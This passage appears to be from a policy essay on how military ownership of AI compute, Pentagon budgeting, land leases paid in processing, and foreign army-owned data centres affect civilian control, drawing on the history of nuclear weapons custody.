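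To test the hypothesis, researchers need a change in military income that is unrelated to politics. Scholars of civil war have used rainfall this way, because it affects poor economies and rebels cannot control it. Prina knew of nothing similar for military companies. Copper prices come close for Chile's levy, but the evidence there fits the hypothesis poorly. China's 1998 order and Chile's 2019 repeal are less useful as tests, because civilians probably try to take away an army's income only when they expect the army to obey.

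Causation can also run both ways. An army may use its political strength to win its first companies, then use those companies to keep that strength after the original reason for it has gone. Pakistan is the most likely example, because its officers have kept their businesses under both civilian and military governments. In all these cases, income plausibly does more to preserve an army's autonomy than to create it.

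### Earmarked, earned and hidden income

Income that a law reserves for the armed forces is the kind least dangerous to civilian control. A legislature can know roughly how much it is and end it with an ordinary vote, unless the constitution protects it. But the legislature loses its yearly chance to ask questions and withhold money. Chile could have avoided much of the trouble, without taking any money from the armed forces, by publishing the law, giving it an expiry date and letting the public auditor inspect what the money bought.

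Income from companies is harder to take back, because a company has employees, suppliers and pensioners who will defend it. How far it frees an army from civilian oversight depends on who appoints the managers, reads the accounts and decides what happens to the profits. Civilians can sometimes gain these powers without owning the companies. After Argentina's dictatorship ended in 1983, the new government put civilians in charge of the military's arms industry but failed to transfer its ownership, according to Panoramas' *Partial Military Industry Reform* (2018). Even without that transfer, a civilian manager can show a minister the accounts. If officers hold all three powers, as they largely did in Myanmar, the companies are outside civilian control even if parliament still provides most of the army's money.

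Hidden income escapes oversight by definition, but it doesn't always make the armed forces independent. Much depends on whether the money goes to an institution or to a person. A high command with a secret fund could pay for an operation that the legislature had refused to finance. A general who sells promotions makes himself richer but gives the army nothing to spend. He also commits a crime that his rulers can use against him, so corruption can make him more dependent on the leader who protects him. Selling promotions still harms the armed forces, because officers who bought their promotions may be bad at their jobs.

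## How does the American military pay for its computing power?

American law makes it hard for the armed forces to earn and keep their own income, as the militaries of Egypt and Myanmar do. The Constitution lets officials take money out of the Treasury only under an appropriation, and it limits each appropriation for armies to two years. The U.S. Code's *Custodians of money* section requires officials who receive money for the government "from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury without deducting anything, and officials who keep it can lose their jobs.

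If the Army sold a university $1 million of processing on spare chips, the money would go to the Treasury. The Army could spend it only if Congress appropriated it or had passed a law making an exception, as it has for some income, including rent from military land.

The Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations doesn't apply to the Navy or, as the executive branch reads it, to Army equipment. Congress usually gives the Pentagon one year to commit operating money, two years for research money and three years for most equipment money.

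### Yearly appropriations and rented processing

Congress can set precise terms for a yearly appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would give the Army $56,052,343,000 for the pay and related costs of active-duty soldiers in the year ending 30 September 2027. It would also reserve $42,156,000 of the Army National Guard's personnel money for a partnership programme, and let the Guard keep $6,323,000 of that for an extra year.

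Congress has less precise control over AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands mostly buy it with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs. Congress has created a separate appropriation for software, but it is still a limited pilot. Congress therefore approves a large operating account, and each command decides how much of its share to spend on software instead of flying hours.

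The war on Iran showed how little say Congress may have in that decision. The war drained the operating accounts, so commands had less to spend on AI just as the president was ordering them to adopt it faster. In June the White House asked for $67.1 billion in emergency defence money but set none of it aside for AI software. Lackey wants Congress to add a specific budget line for it. His company sells such software, as he acknowledges, but the line would also let members of Congress see what they were paying for.

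Rented computing power is even harder to find in a budget. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. The ceiling limits the total value of orders, and each office pays for its orders from money Congress has already appropriated. A member of Congress who wanted to know how much went on AI would have to collect orders from many offices and separate AI from email and storage.

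Renting gives Congress strong control over future use. An office that rents 1,000 chips this year needs funding for them again next year, and if Congress cuts its budget, the office may have to give them up.

### The $46 billion request

For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, the administration described this as a move from fragmented computing systems to a unified architecture.

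Other reports give smaller figures. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the AI Arsenal initiative, a $29.5 billion Pentagon plan to build secure data centres at several sites and equip them with a first set of AI chips and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion line in the Pentagon's procurement budget for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure".

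These figures are consistent if the $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion are separate parts of the $46 billion. That would leave $12.3 billion for other AI infrastructure, though this split is only inferred by subtraction. If the $4.2 billion belongs to the AI Arsenal initiative, the remainder is $16.5 billion. Either way, adding the $29.5 billion to the $46 billion would count it twice.

If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building, network and power supply, the $46 billion request would pay for 920,000 chips. The hypothetical service that answered fifty questions a day for each of the Pentagon's three million staff needed fewer than 900. Civilian agencies would probably use some of the new capacity, since a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government.

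Congress received little detail about at least part of this spending. The $4.2 billion line doesn't include the name of the agency that would spend the money or a breakdown by project, and Defence Blog notes that the programme received nothing in 2025 or 2026. Members had no earlier spending to help them judge whether the price was reasonable.

### Paying for data centres through reconciliation

The administration asked for the $46 billion through reconciliation, as it did for nearly all of the increase in the autonomous warfare group's budget. Jules Hurst, performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, said the department had put priorities into the reconciliation request to gain flexibility in how and when it spent the money. He said the department would work out a new strategy with the White House and Congress if they rejected that route.

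This flexibility left Congress with little control over when the Pentagon used the defence money approved in 2025. Congress passed roughly $150 billion through reconciliation and gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit most of it. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon instead used the full amount in a single fiscal year, which Republicans criticised. The Senate Appropriations Committee, however, complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money almost a year after the law passed. Both accounts could be right if the Pentagon counted all the money towards one year's budget but was slow to sign contracts.

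House appropriators argued that annual appropriations bills should fund purchases the Pentagon must repeat. That argument applies better to chips, which become outdated within several years, than to the buildings that house them. The Pentagon could reasonably treat a building as a one-off investment, but it would need to replace the chips long before the building wore out.

Congress would keep some control over data centres that it had paid for all at once, because it would still have to fund their electricity, staff and repairs. If each of the 920,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity cost 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power bill would be about $900 million a year, or 2 per cent of the $46 billion. A later Congress could refuse to pay that bill, but members would find it harder to defend leaving expensive equipment idle than declining to buy it.

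#### What the Senate's yearly bill would fund

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the yearly defence bill. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities the committee would fund this way, but doesn't mention AI infrastructure.

The bill could not have moved the whole AI request. New multi-year munitions contracts take up $40.6 billion of the $69 billion, and additional money for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, takes up about $9 billion. That leaves less than $20 billion for everything else, which may or may not include some AI infrastructure.

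#### Whether reconciliation can still pass

Republicans had not agreed on a reconciliation bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500. In July the House had narrowly passed a budget resolution, the first step, but it covered only $60 billion for urgent needs related to Iran. House Republicans meant to deal with the larger defence request in a later bill. The Senate had not considered a budget resolution.

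On 10 November Senate Republicans reportedly urged their party to pass a bill before the new Congress convened. They needed nearly all their members' votes, and some departing members might not turn up. If they haven't passed a bill by 3 January, the $46 billion, like the money for drones, will need Democratic votes.

A stopgap funding law would be little help to the Pentagon, because the $4.2 billion budget line had no money in 2026 and would continue to have none. The Senate committee also points out that stopgap laws don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

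### How a developer can pay rent without money

The armed forces also hold a lot of land, some of it suitable for data centres. Under an enhanced use lease, a private developer leases military land for a long period and may pay in goods or services instead of money.

The U.S. Code's *Leases* section lets the civilian secretary of a military department lease out land that the department controls but doesn't currently need. A lease normally lasts no more than five years, but the secretary can approve a longer one if it promotes national defence or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least the fair market value, which the secretary determines.

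If the developer pays rent in cash, the department deposits it in a special Treasury account and can spend it only in amounts that Congress provides in an appropriation act. The permitted purposes include buildings, repairs and utilities, but not buying computing power. The department must reserve at least half of the money for the base that earned it.

Payment in kind goes straight from the developer to the department, so Congress doesn't appropriate it. The developer may build or repair military facilities, supply electricity or provide "other services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property". A secretary could plausibly accept processing as one of these services, since it is what happens at a data centre, although the law doesn't mention it.

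A developer can also pay rent by constructing a building for the armed forces. Congress normally has to authorise a military construction project, but it doesn't have to authorise new facilities that a service accepts as rent. The Army could therefore acquire a secure computer hall without asking Congress to approve the project. The hall could even be on another base, because the secretary can accept payment at any property under his control.

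One clause bars leases that commit the department to paying the developer more than $500,000 a year, which keeps the Army from using leases to make much larger deals. If the Army wanted more processing than the land was worth, it would have to buy the rest under another arrangement, normally a contract funded with appropriated money.

### Notice without a vote

Congress does hear about large leases. If the land's estimated rental value exceeds $750,000 a year, the U.S. Code's *Real property transactions* section requires the department to report to the armed services committees of both houses before inviting offers. The department must then wait until the first 14 days of the month covered by the report have passed. Before signing the lease, it must submit a second report describing the rent, including anything the developer will provide in kind, and wait again.

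The committees don't vote on these reports. A member who objected could question the secretary in a hearing or threaten something else the Army wanted, and an unhappy committee chair might well get the terms changed. But Congress would have to pass a law to stop a determined secretary, and it can rarely do that in 14 days. The rule also doesn't send the reports to the appropriations committees, so members deciding how much computing power the Army should buy might not know how much a developer was already providing.

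A secretary can skip the advance notice if he determines that a lease results from a war, a declared national emergency or a contingency operation, a category that covers many overseas missions. He must then report the lease within 30 days after signing it. The United States usually has dozens of national emergencies in force, but he would have to connect the lease to one of them.

Congress used to require more information. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Leases* section record that until 2002 the defence secretary had to send the defence committees a yearly account of the rents, with an explanation of every new lease. Until 2008 a department that wanted to accept more than $500,000 of payment in kind had to report the deal and wait 30 days. In 2011 Congress largely rearranged the reporting rules, deleting several from the leasing law but adding the present two-stage notice to the law on property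 transactions. The loss of the yearly account matters more for oversight, because an account can show whether a developer delivered what it promised in the notice.

Some of this information should still exist inside the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's manual of financial rules, *DoD 7000.14-R*, includes guidance on receiving, reporting and accounting for payment in kind. Congress could ask for the records, but it would need to know which leases to ask about.

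### The Army's data-centre leases

In 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to lease land to private data-centre developers. The Army offered land on four bases in February 2026. In March, under its enhanced use lease programme, it chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, DefenseScoop reported. The Texas data centre could need more power than the city of El Paso, according to Mother Jones.

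In November, the Army invited proposals for data centres at nine bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists sites from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would run for 25 years, about as long as twelve two-year army appropriations, and the Army might extend them. The secretary must normally keep the right to cancel a lease at any time, but may waive it if he thinks this serves national defence or the public interest.

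The conditions suggest the Army wants electricity more than computing power. It will consider a power plant with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. If the public grid fails, the site must restore power within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027. Democrats will have taken over the committees by then, so they should receive the notices the Army must send before signing any lease.

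### What the rent could buy

How much processing a lease could provide depends on the rent and the price of processing. If a developer owed $10 million a year in rent, the Army took all of it as processing, and an hour on one chip cost $2, the rent would buy 5 million chip-hours a year. A chip running continuously provides 8,760 hours a year, so the Army would get the use of about 570 chips.

That would cover roughly two-thirds of the imaginary question-answering service for the Pentagon's staff. It would also be enough to train the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model, which needed about 4.2 million chip-hours. Training would take ten months on 570 chips, or about five weeks if the developer let the Army use its hours all at once on 5,000 chips.

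The rent may be too high. On a 1,000-acre site, $10 million a year would be $10,000 an acre, far more than most desert could earn from grazing. A developer might still pay it for a secure site with room for a power plant. The law sets fair market value as a minimum, so a developer eager to start building could offer more.

The Army's computing power depends as much on the price of processing as on the rent. If the developer valued its processing at $4 an hour when the market price was $2, the Army would get only 285 chips. It would in effect lose half of the rent, and the loss would not appear in any appropriation. If the market price instead fell from $2 to $1, the same rent would provide about 1,140 chips. This would double the Army's computing power without a vote, much as rising copper prices increased the income of Chile's armed forces.

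### Attempts in Congress to restrict the leases

Members of Congress have objected to the data centres for reasons including pollution, electricity prices and Chinese equipment. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to ban AI data centres on all federal land, including military bases. Republican appropriators rejected it, and she later introduced the ban as a separate bill.

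Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, had more success with a narrower rule. Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) reports that his measure would stop the Pentagon from leasing land for a data centre unless the developer agreed not to use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House Armed Services Committee put the measure in its defence policy bill. The Army called it an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. The Army may be right that the rule would be hard to meet, since it could cover a Chinese-made fan as well as a Chinese-made chip. The measure would make equipment safer from foreign tampering, but it wouldn't give Congress more say over the rent.

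Garamendi (2026), a California Democrat, proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8800* that the defence secretary submit a certification to the armed services committees at least 90 days before agreeing to a commercial data centre. The secretary would have to state which military programmes would use the data centre's processing, whether commercial customers would use it too, and what the contract provided if the developer failed to deliver its payment in kind. Once the data centre was running, the secretary would report every year on its military uses.

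Garamendi's amendment would not have required a vote either. But 90 days is enough time to hold a hearing and draft a restriction, and the yearly report would have told members how the armed forces were using the computing power. Mother Jones reports that Mills's was the only measure regulating data centres to enter the committee's bill, which implies that Garamendi's failed.

House appropriators also added language to their defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases, and approved the bill by 34 votes to 27, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). This scrutiny could bring the leases to the attention of the members who decide the Pentagon's computing budget.

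### How much consent Congress would lose

The military pays for computing power with money that Congress must approve each year, but members often can't tell how much computing power they have paid for. Better accounts would fix most of that problem without changing who approves the spending.

Reconciliation would weaken Congress's control over by far the largest sum. Both houses would still have to pass the bill, so the Pentagon could not build its data centres without their approval. But Congress would decide on the $46 billion once, then vote each year mainly on running costs until the chips needed replacing. The minority party would also lose influence, because its senators could not filibuster the bill. Democrats are about to gain more from reconciliation than Republicans in this respect, since the majority controls what goes into such a bill.

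Congress would not have to vote on an individual lease whose rent was paid in computing power. It passed the leasing law and can amend it, but that is much more general consent than approving a particular purchase. The example lease would be worth $250 million over 25 years, about 0.5 per cent of the $46 billion request. If the Army signed similar leases at Fort Bliss, Dugway and all nine bases it offered in November, it could use about 6,300 chips, compared with the 920,000 that the request might buy.

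Leases therefore pose a small threat to Congress's control of the military budget as a whole. They could matter more for a single project, because 6,300 chips could train the hypothetical model in about four weeks. The Army could train it this way only if developers paid for their leases in computing power, and in its November conditions the Army asked for power plants instead.

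## Would owning its compute free a military from civilian control?

A military that owns its chips doesn't have to buy computing power from anyone else. If Congress approved the $46 billion request, the US government would own a great many chips, and armies elsewhere can acquire theirs through military companies. How far this would loosen civilian control depends on whether compute works like the assets that have shielded other armed forces from it, such as Chile's copper levy or an army-owned cement firm.

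### Processing is not money

A military that owns a cement firm can use the profits to pay for housing, fuel or a retired colonel's salary, but a data centre produces computing power, which can't replace tank fuel if parliament cuts the fuel budget.

A military that owned its compute could also rent it out, and 10,000 chips rented all year at $2 an hour each would bring in about $175 million. Mari Energies, a Pakistani gas producer in which the military's Fauji Foundation holds a large stake, treats data centres as this kind of business. Its chief executive says in Gulf News' *MariEnergies* that the company invested in them, and in mining, to protect itself against swings in oil and gas prices. But a military can't use processing time it has sold, so it has to choose between income and capability. American forces would have little reason to sell, because the proceeds would normally go to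 the Treasury.

### Chips age faster than mines

A copper mine or a cement kiln can work for decades, but cloud companies expect their servers to last only a few years. In 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, and Meta set its own at five and a half. These are accounting estimates, and a chip may run for longer, but it falls behind newer ones. According to *Résolution 57*, a report by the Vietnamese news agency VNA on a new supercomputer, Nvidia's B200 has three times the training capacity of the previous generation and runs finished models 15 times as fast.

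The need to replace chips gives a legislature more leverage than the electricity bill does. Suppose chips and servers made up $30 billion of the $46 billion request. Replacing them every five years would cost $6 billion a year, more than six times the estimated cost of electricity. If Congress refused to pay, the existing machines would keep running, but within a few years the Pentagon would be well behind any rival that had kept buying new ones.

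Falling behind on chips matters most in a contest with another advanced military, because the rival keeps buying newer ones. Five-year-old chips might still be good enough to monitor a country's own citizens.

### Who supplies the chips, power and engineers

A cement firm can get most of what it needs at home, but the supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the world's AI chips range from about 60 to 90 per cent, depending partly on whether they count the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and three companies produce almost all the fast memory the chips need.

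This concentration gives power to the governments that control exports, which may not include the one the army is supposed to obey. VNA notes that export controls restrict access to the B200 worldwide. If Washington stopped chip sales to Vietnam's army, the army would be weaker but no more answerable to Vietnamese civilians. Only a country such as the United States has a government that both commands the armed forces and has authority over the leading chip designer.

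Buyers can also turn to a rival supplier. Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026) describes how a reported bid by the Chinese firm Huawei to build a data centre in Egypt led Washington to promote an American alternative.

Electricity is easier for a country's own civilians to control. If they run the grid, they can disconnect a military data centre in an afternoon, unless it has its own power plant. The plants that the US Army wants on its leased land would protect bases from a deliberate cut-off as well as a grid failure. Civilians would then have to stop fuel deliveries, and a site with 14 days of reserves could outlast a short political crisis.

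Models are the weakest of these constraints. Viettel, a Vietnamese military company, adapts Nvidia's Nemotron model to Vietnamese, according to Việt Nam News' *Viettel partners with NVIDIA to build sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026). Once an army has a copy of such a model on its own machines, the supplier can withhold the next version but can't easily take back the old one.

The engineers who run the machines could refuse to work, but there are few of them. VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam có Trung tâm dữ liệu AI đầu tiên khu vực* reports that Viettel operates 14 data centres with 500 engineers and specialists. A government could watch or bribe 500 people much more easily than an army of conscripts, though a walkout by the engineers would also disrupt its work sooner.

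### The building is visible and the work is not

Large data centres are hard to hide. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Iran and the United States had attacked at least five in the Gulf region, and that satellite images showed extensive damage to one that Amazon owned in Bahrain. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that at the end of November a senior Iranian official threatened further attacks if the United States struck Iran again.

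Iran justified its second attack on the Bahrain site by claiming that Amazon served American military intelligence. Nobody could have confirmed that by looking at the building. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" to show that they hold military data, and that one site can hold both military and commercial data.

A senator could tell roughly how hard the chips in a Pentagon data centre were working from its electricity use, but she would have difficulty finding out what they were computing. This problem doesn't arise with an army-owned cement firm, which may hide its profits but is known to make cement.

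A military that runs its own machines in its own building also has no outside host that could check its business records for evidence of how the machines are used, as Microsoft could in the Israeli case.

A military can also easily change what it uses its chips for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* argues that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI. Officers who obtained a data centre to sort medical records could use it to process intercepted calls the same evening. They would not need a new building or contract, so an audit of their spending would not reveal the change.

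### Twelve chips and ten thousand readers

A military can use copper revenue or cement profits to pay people, but those people can still refuse an order. Compute can replace some of them, which makes it more dangerous to civilian control than revenue of the same value.

Suppose a security service wants to read 10 million private messages a day. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each could read 960 in an eight-hour shift, so the service would need more than 10,000 clerks. Some of them would probably object, or tell a journalist. If a message and the model's assessment of it came to 200 fragments of text, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would need a tenth of a second per message on one of our imaginary chips. Twelve chips could process all the messages, and would cost $600,000 at the price assumed for the Pentagon's data centres.

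A real system would need more chips, and people to act on what it found, and it would make many mistakes. But even 100 chips would be a tiny purchase by military standards, and a legislature that looked only at large sums would miss it. Each of the leases that seemed trivial beside a $46 billion budget request could supply several hundred chips.

### How ownership weakens a threat

In the simplified version of Feaver's theory, an officer obeys when the likely punishment outweighs what he gains by shirking. The general who gains 4 by keeping a targeting model he has orders to give up might face ministers who threaten to cut his programme's funds rather than dismiss him.

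If he rents his compute, the cut would stop all of his AI work and he would lose 10, so he still obeys whenever the chance of being caught and punished is above 0.4. If his unit owns its chips, he can carry on for a few years without new money and would lose only 6 from the same cut, so he obeys only when that chance is above 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

The ten auditors in the original example, who brought the chance of detection to 0.5, would no longer be enough. If each extra auditor found as many breaches as the others, it would take 14 auditors to make the general obey, or 27 if the secure facility halved the number of breaches each could find. If owning the chips reduced the general's loss from the cut to 5, even perfect detection would fail, because ministers would punish only three-quarters of breaches and his expected loss would be at most 3.75.

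If ministers can dismiss him, however, he would lose his access to the chips along with his post, so the penalty would be 10 again. Owning compute weakens threats to an institution's budget much more than threats to an officer's career, so civilians who appoint and remove commanders still have strong control over the armed forces.

### The civilian case for government ownership

Public ownership of compute can also help civilians control the military. Umer (2026) warns in *The High Stakes of Pakistan’s Push for AI Sovereignty* that foreign AI providers can know more about how a country uses their systems than its own government does. If defence depended on those providers, a diplomatic quarrel could disrupt it. A government that owns its data centre reduces that risk and can require logs that a company might refuse to hand over.

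The Pentagon's proposed data centres would legally belong to the government, and a defence secretary could assign their chips to other work. Officers in Egypt or Pakistan have far more freedom to decide how to use the profits of a military business. The argument that a military with its own compute would remain under civilian control is strongest when civilians in the government, and not only officers, hold the administrator accounts and can read the logs.

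### Militaries that already own data centres

There is little evidence so far that armed forces with their own businesses have acquired much AI compute. The clearest case is Vietnam's Viettel (the Military Industry and Telecoms Group), which belongs to the defence ministry. VietnamPlus reports that its Hoa Lac 2 data centre has more than 100 server clusters with Nvidia's H200 chips, and that companies can use this computing power without buying hardware. Viettel also has 22 of Nvidia's DGX B200 systems, each with eight chips.

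There is no obvious sign that Viettel has escaped civilian control. VNA presents the purchase of the B200 systems as carrying out a December 2024 resolution of the Communist Party's Politburo. The army's company was doing what the ruling party wanted, as China's army did when it gave up its businesses. The public record doesn't show how much of the systems' computing power the army uses, or who would notice if it used more.

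In Pakistan, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif opened an AI data centre called Karakoram-01 on 24 July 2026. Bilal (2026) reports in *PM Shehbaz Launches Pakistan's First AI-Ready Data Center Campus* that Mari Energies owns a majority of the centre's developer, Sky47, through a subsidiary. The Fauji Foundation holds 40 per cent of Mari, and the foundation's chief executive, a retired general, chairs Mari's board, according to Profit's *Mari Energies reappoints Lt Gen Anwar Ali Hyder as board chairman* (2025). The foundation's indirect share of Sky47 is therefore between 20 and 40 per cent. The government and the national oil company each hold 20 per cent of Mari, so the state could contest the foundation's influence.

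Pakistan Today's *PM inaugurates Sky47 data centre in Islamabad* (2026) reports that the data centre has a capacity of 8.5 megawatts. That could power about 6,000 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, though much of the power will presumably go to ordinary servers. Nothing public suggests that the army trains or runs military AI there.

Sharif plans to connect all government institutions to the new infrastructure, according to Daily Pakistan's *What is Sky47 and How will Pakistan's Largest Data Center, AI Cloud*. Civilian ministries might then keep their records with a company whose parent's chairman is a retired general. Ministers might hesitate to confront the army if they thought it could read their files or interrupt their services, even if it never used the chips itself. Good encryption and a second supplier would reduce that risk.

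Egypt's army has data centres in its new headquarters, the Octagon. New Lines Magazine's *Egypt’s Counterrevolution Erects a Monument to Its Own Survival* mentions them alongside communications and simulation facilities but gives no indication that they contain AI chips. President Sisi said at the opening that the state had moved its leadership out of Cairo to prevent a repeat of the sieges of government buildings during past unrest. The location would make the data centres as hard for crowds to reach as the leadership.

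iAfrica's *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* reports that private firms, including Vodafone's business arm, are to build Egypt's first large AI data centre, and that the ministries of electricity, communications and investment are planning more. This civilian arrangement is surprising in a country whose army makes cement and household appliances, although military contractors could still construct the buildings.

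There is even less evidence about Iran. A consortium with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that answers to the supreme leader, bought control of the national telephone company in 2009. The Guards may well have had access to ordinary data centres as a result. Recorded Future found that a vice-president's office oversees the country's AI strategy. There appears to be no public proof that the Guards own a large AI data centre, but they would have good reason to hide one during a war in which the United States has bombed an Iranian data centre.

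### When compute becomes an independent resource base

A stock of chips makes a military independent for only a few years unless it can also replace them without the legislature's consent. It could pay for replacements by renting out processing time. Assume that a chip costs $50,000 including its share of the building, lasts five years and uses about $1,000 of electricity a year. If the military rented it out 70 per cent of the time at $2 an hour, it would earn about $61,000 over the chip's life. That would cover the electricity and a replacement, with about $6,000 left for staff and repairs. The military could then use the other 30 per cent of the processing time indefinitely without a vote in the legislature.

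The margin is thin, because at $1 an hour the army could not pay for a replacement even if it rented the chip out all the time, and rental prices usually fall as a chip ages. Chile's armed forces did not face this risk with their share of copper sales.

A military could also escape civilian control of its compute if a compliant treasury paid for it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sums up the financing of military projects in Egypt as "The government borrows and repays, the president and the military spend." Such an army doesn't need its data centre to make money, because nobody with the power to refuse funding will question the cost.

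Compute gives the armed forces a resource independent of civilians when they can replace and power their chips without the legislature's yearly consent, and can decide what to run on them without telling civilians. American forces don't meet the first condition, although budget reconciliation would let them go several years between large requests. Viettel, Vietnam's military-owned telecom company, may come close to meeting it through commercial revenue, but the Communist Party still decides who runs the company.

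A military can become dangerous with much less than full independence, since the twelve chips in the surveillance example would work for years on a budget too small for anyone to notice. In a country like Chile, where the president can dismiss commanders, civilians could still punish the officer responsible if they found out. Myanmar's elected government could not have punished its commander-in-chief even if it had known about every chip he had.

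## What would civilian control of military compute look like?

The closest precedent is how the United States handled nuclear weapons after 1945. For several years a civilian commission kept the country's atomic bombs, although the armed forces would have dropped them in a war.

### How civilians gained and lost custody of the bomb

In 1945 the Army, which had built the bomb, backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run a new atomic agency. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress rejected it on the grounds that it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A rival bill gave all weapons and nuclear material to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime project, objected to civilian custody, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President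 Truman signed the rival bill on 1 August 1946.

The act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and the services soon asked him to. In 1948 they argued that a fighting force needs a single chain of command that also covers its weapons, and that soldiers can rely only on weapons they have handled and repaired themselves. Truman refused that July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities", according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

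Civilian custody was already weaker than it sounded. At a storage site called Baker, 11 commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. The commission didn't have the staff to do this work itself.

The transfer of custody began with the Korean War. In 1950 Truman sent bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, so that only the cores would have to follow by air. On 6 April 1951 he told the commission's chairman that the Air Force would receive some complete bombs. This ended exclusive civilian control, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

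The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, and the armed forces wanted the weapons spread among bases and ships around the world. A practice alert in 1955 revealed serious delays in transferring them from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. President Eisenhower kept the most powerful bombs in civilian custody that year, so the commission had to station its employees on bases and ships. This was impractical at sea, and in 1956 the commission began to appoint the commanding officers as its custodians, which made them responsible for guarding the bombs from their own forces.

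By 1959 the military held roughly four-fifths of the US nuclear stockpile. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up its last weapons in 1967. Keeping them took only 36 posts and $293,000 a year, but the commission no longer saw any practical purpose in holding about 6 per cent of the stockpile. Missiles on alert had also cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes.

Civilian custody could still be useful near its end. Eisenhower approved a new round of transfers four days before he left office in January 1961. The commission held them up, over the Joint Chiefs' protests, so that President Kennedy could review them. In May Kennedy approved the plan but withheld the additional weapons meant for allied forces.

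### Locks instead of custodians

Officers who had custody of the weapons still needed the president's authority to use them, though presidents sometimes delegated it in advance. Kennedy added a physical barrier. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) ordered "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, which higher authority can withhold until it orders the weapon's use.

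Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials feared an ally might seize a nuclear weapon or a deranged officer might fire one. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness. Feaver, whose early study *Guarding the guardians* traces the custody dispute, calls it "assertive control" when civilians restrict what officers can do instead of trusting them to obey.

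The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the civilian Department of Energy, manages US nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon mounts them on missiles, bombers and submarines, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) explains. The NNSA says leaders from both sit on a Nuclear Weapons Council. Warhead work has its own account in the energy and water bill, separate from the Pentagon's funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities*.

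A civilian agency can still adopt its military customer's priorities. Williams (2026), testifying to the House Armed Services Committee for the NNSA, requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities. He said the agency would no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on producing weapons "at speed" to meet the Pentagon's needs.

### Why chips are harder to guard than bombs

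A warhead has one use and spends almost its whole life in storage, so a lock causes its owner little trouble until someone orders its use. Military chips run many kinds of task all day, and nobody could individually approve millions of requests a day.

The government also controlled the whole supply of bombs, but an officer who can't get time on a government chip may be able to rent one from a cloud company. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than officials can negotiate rules for it.

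Compute is also harder to inspect than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No such measurement shows whether a chip is processing medical records or intercepted calls. Civilians therefore can't control compute just by guarding it. They also need records of who bought it and what it was used for.

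Proposals for the 2027 defence authorisation act have dealt more with how AI is used than with such records. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Garamendi's amendment on data-centre leases, which apparently failed, came closer to overseeing compute.

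### A budget line for compute

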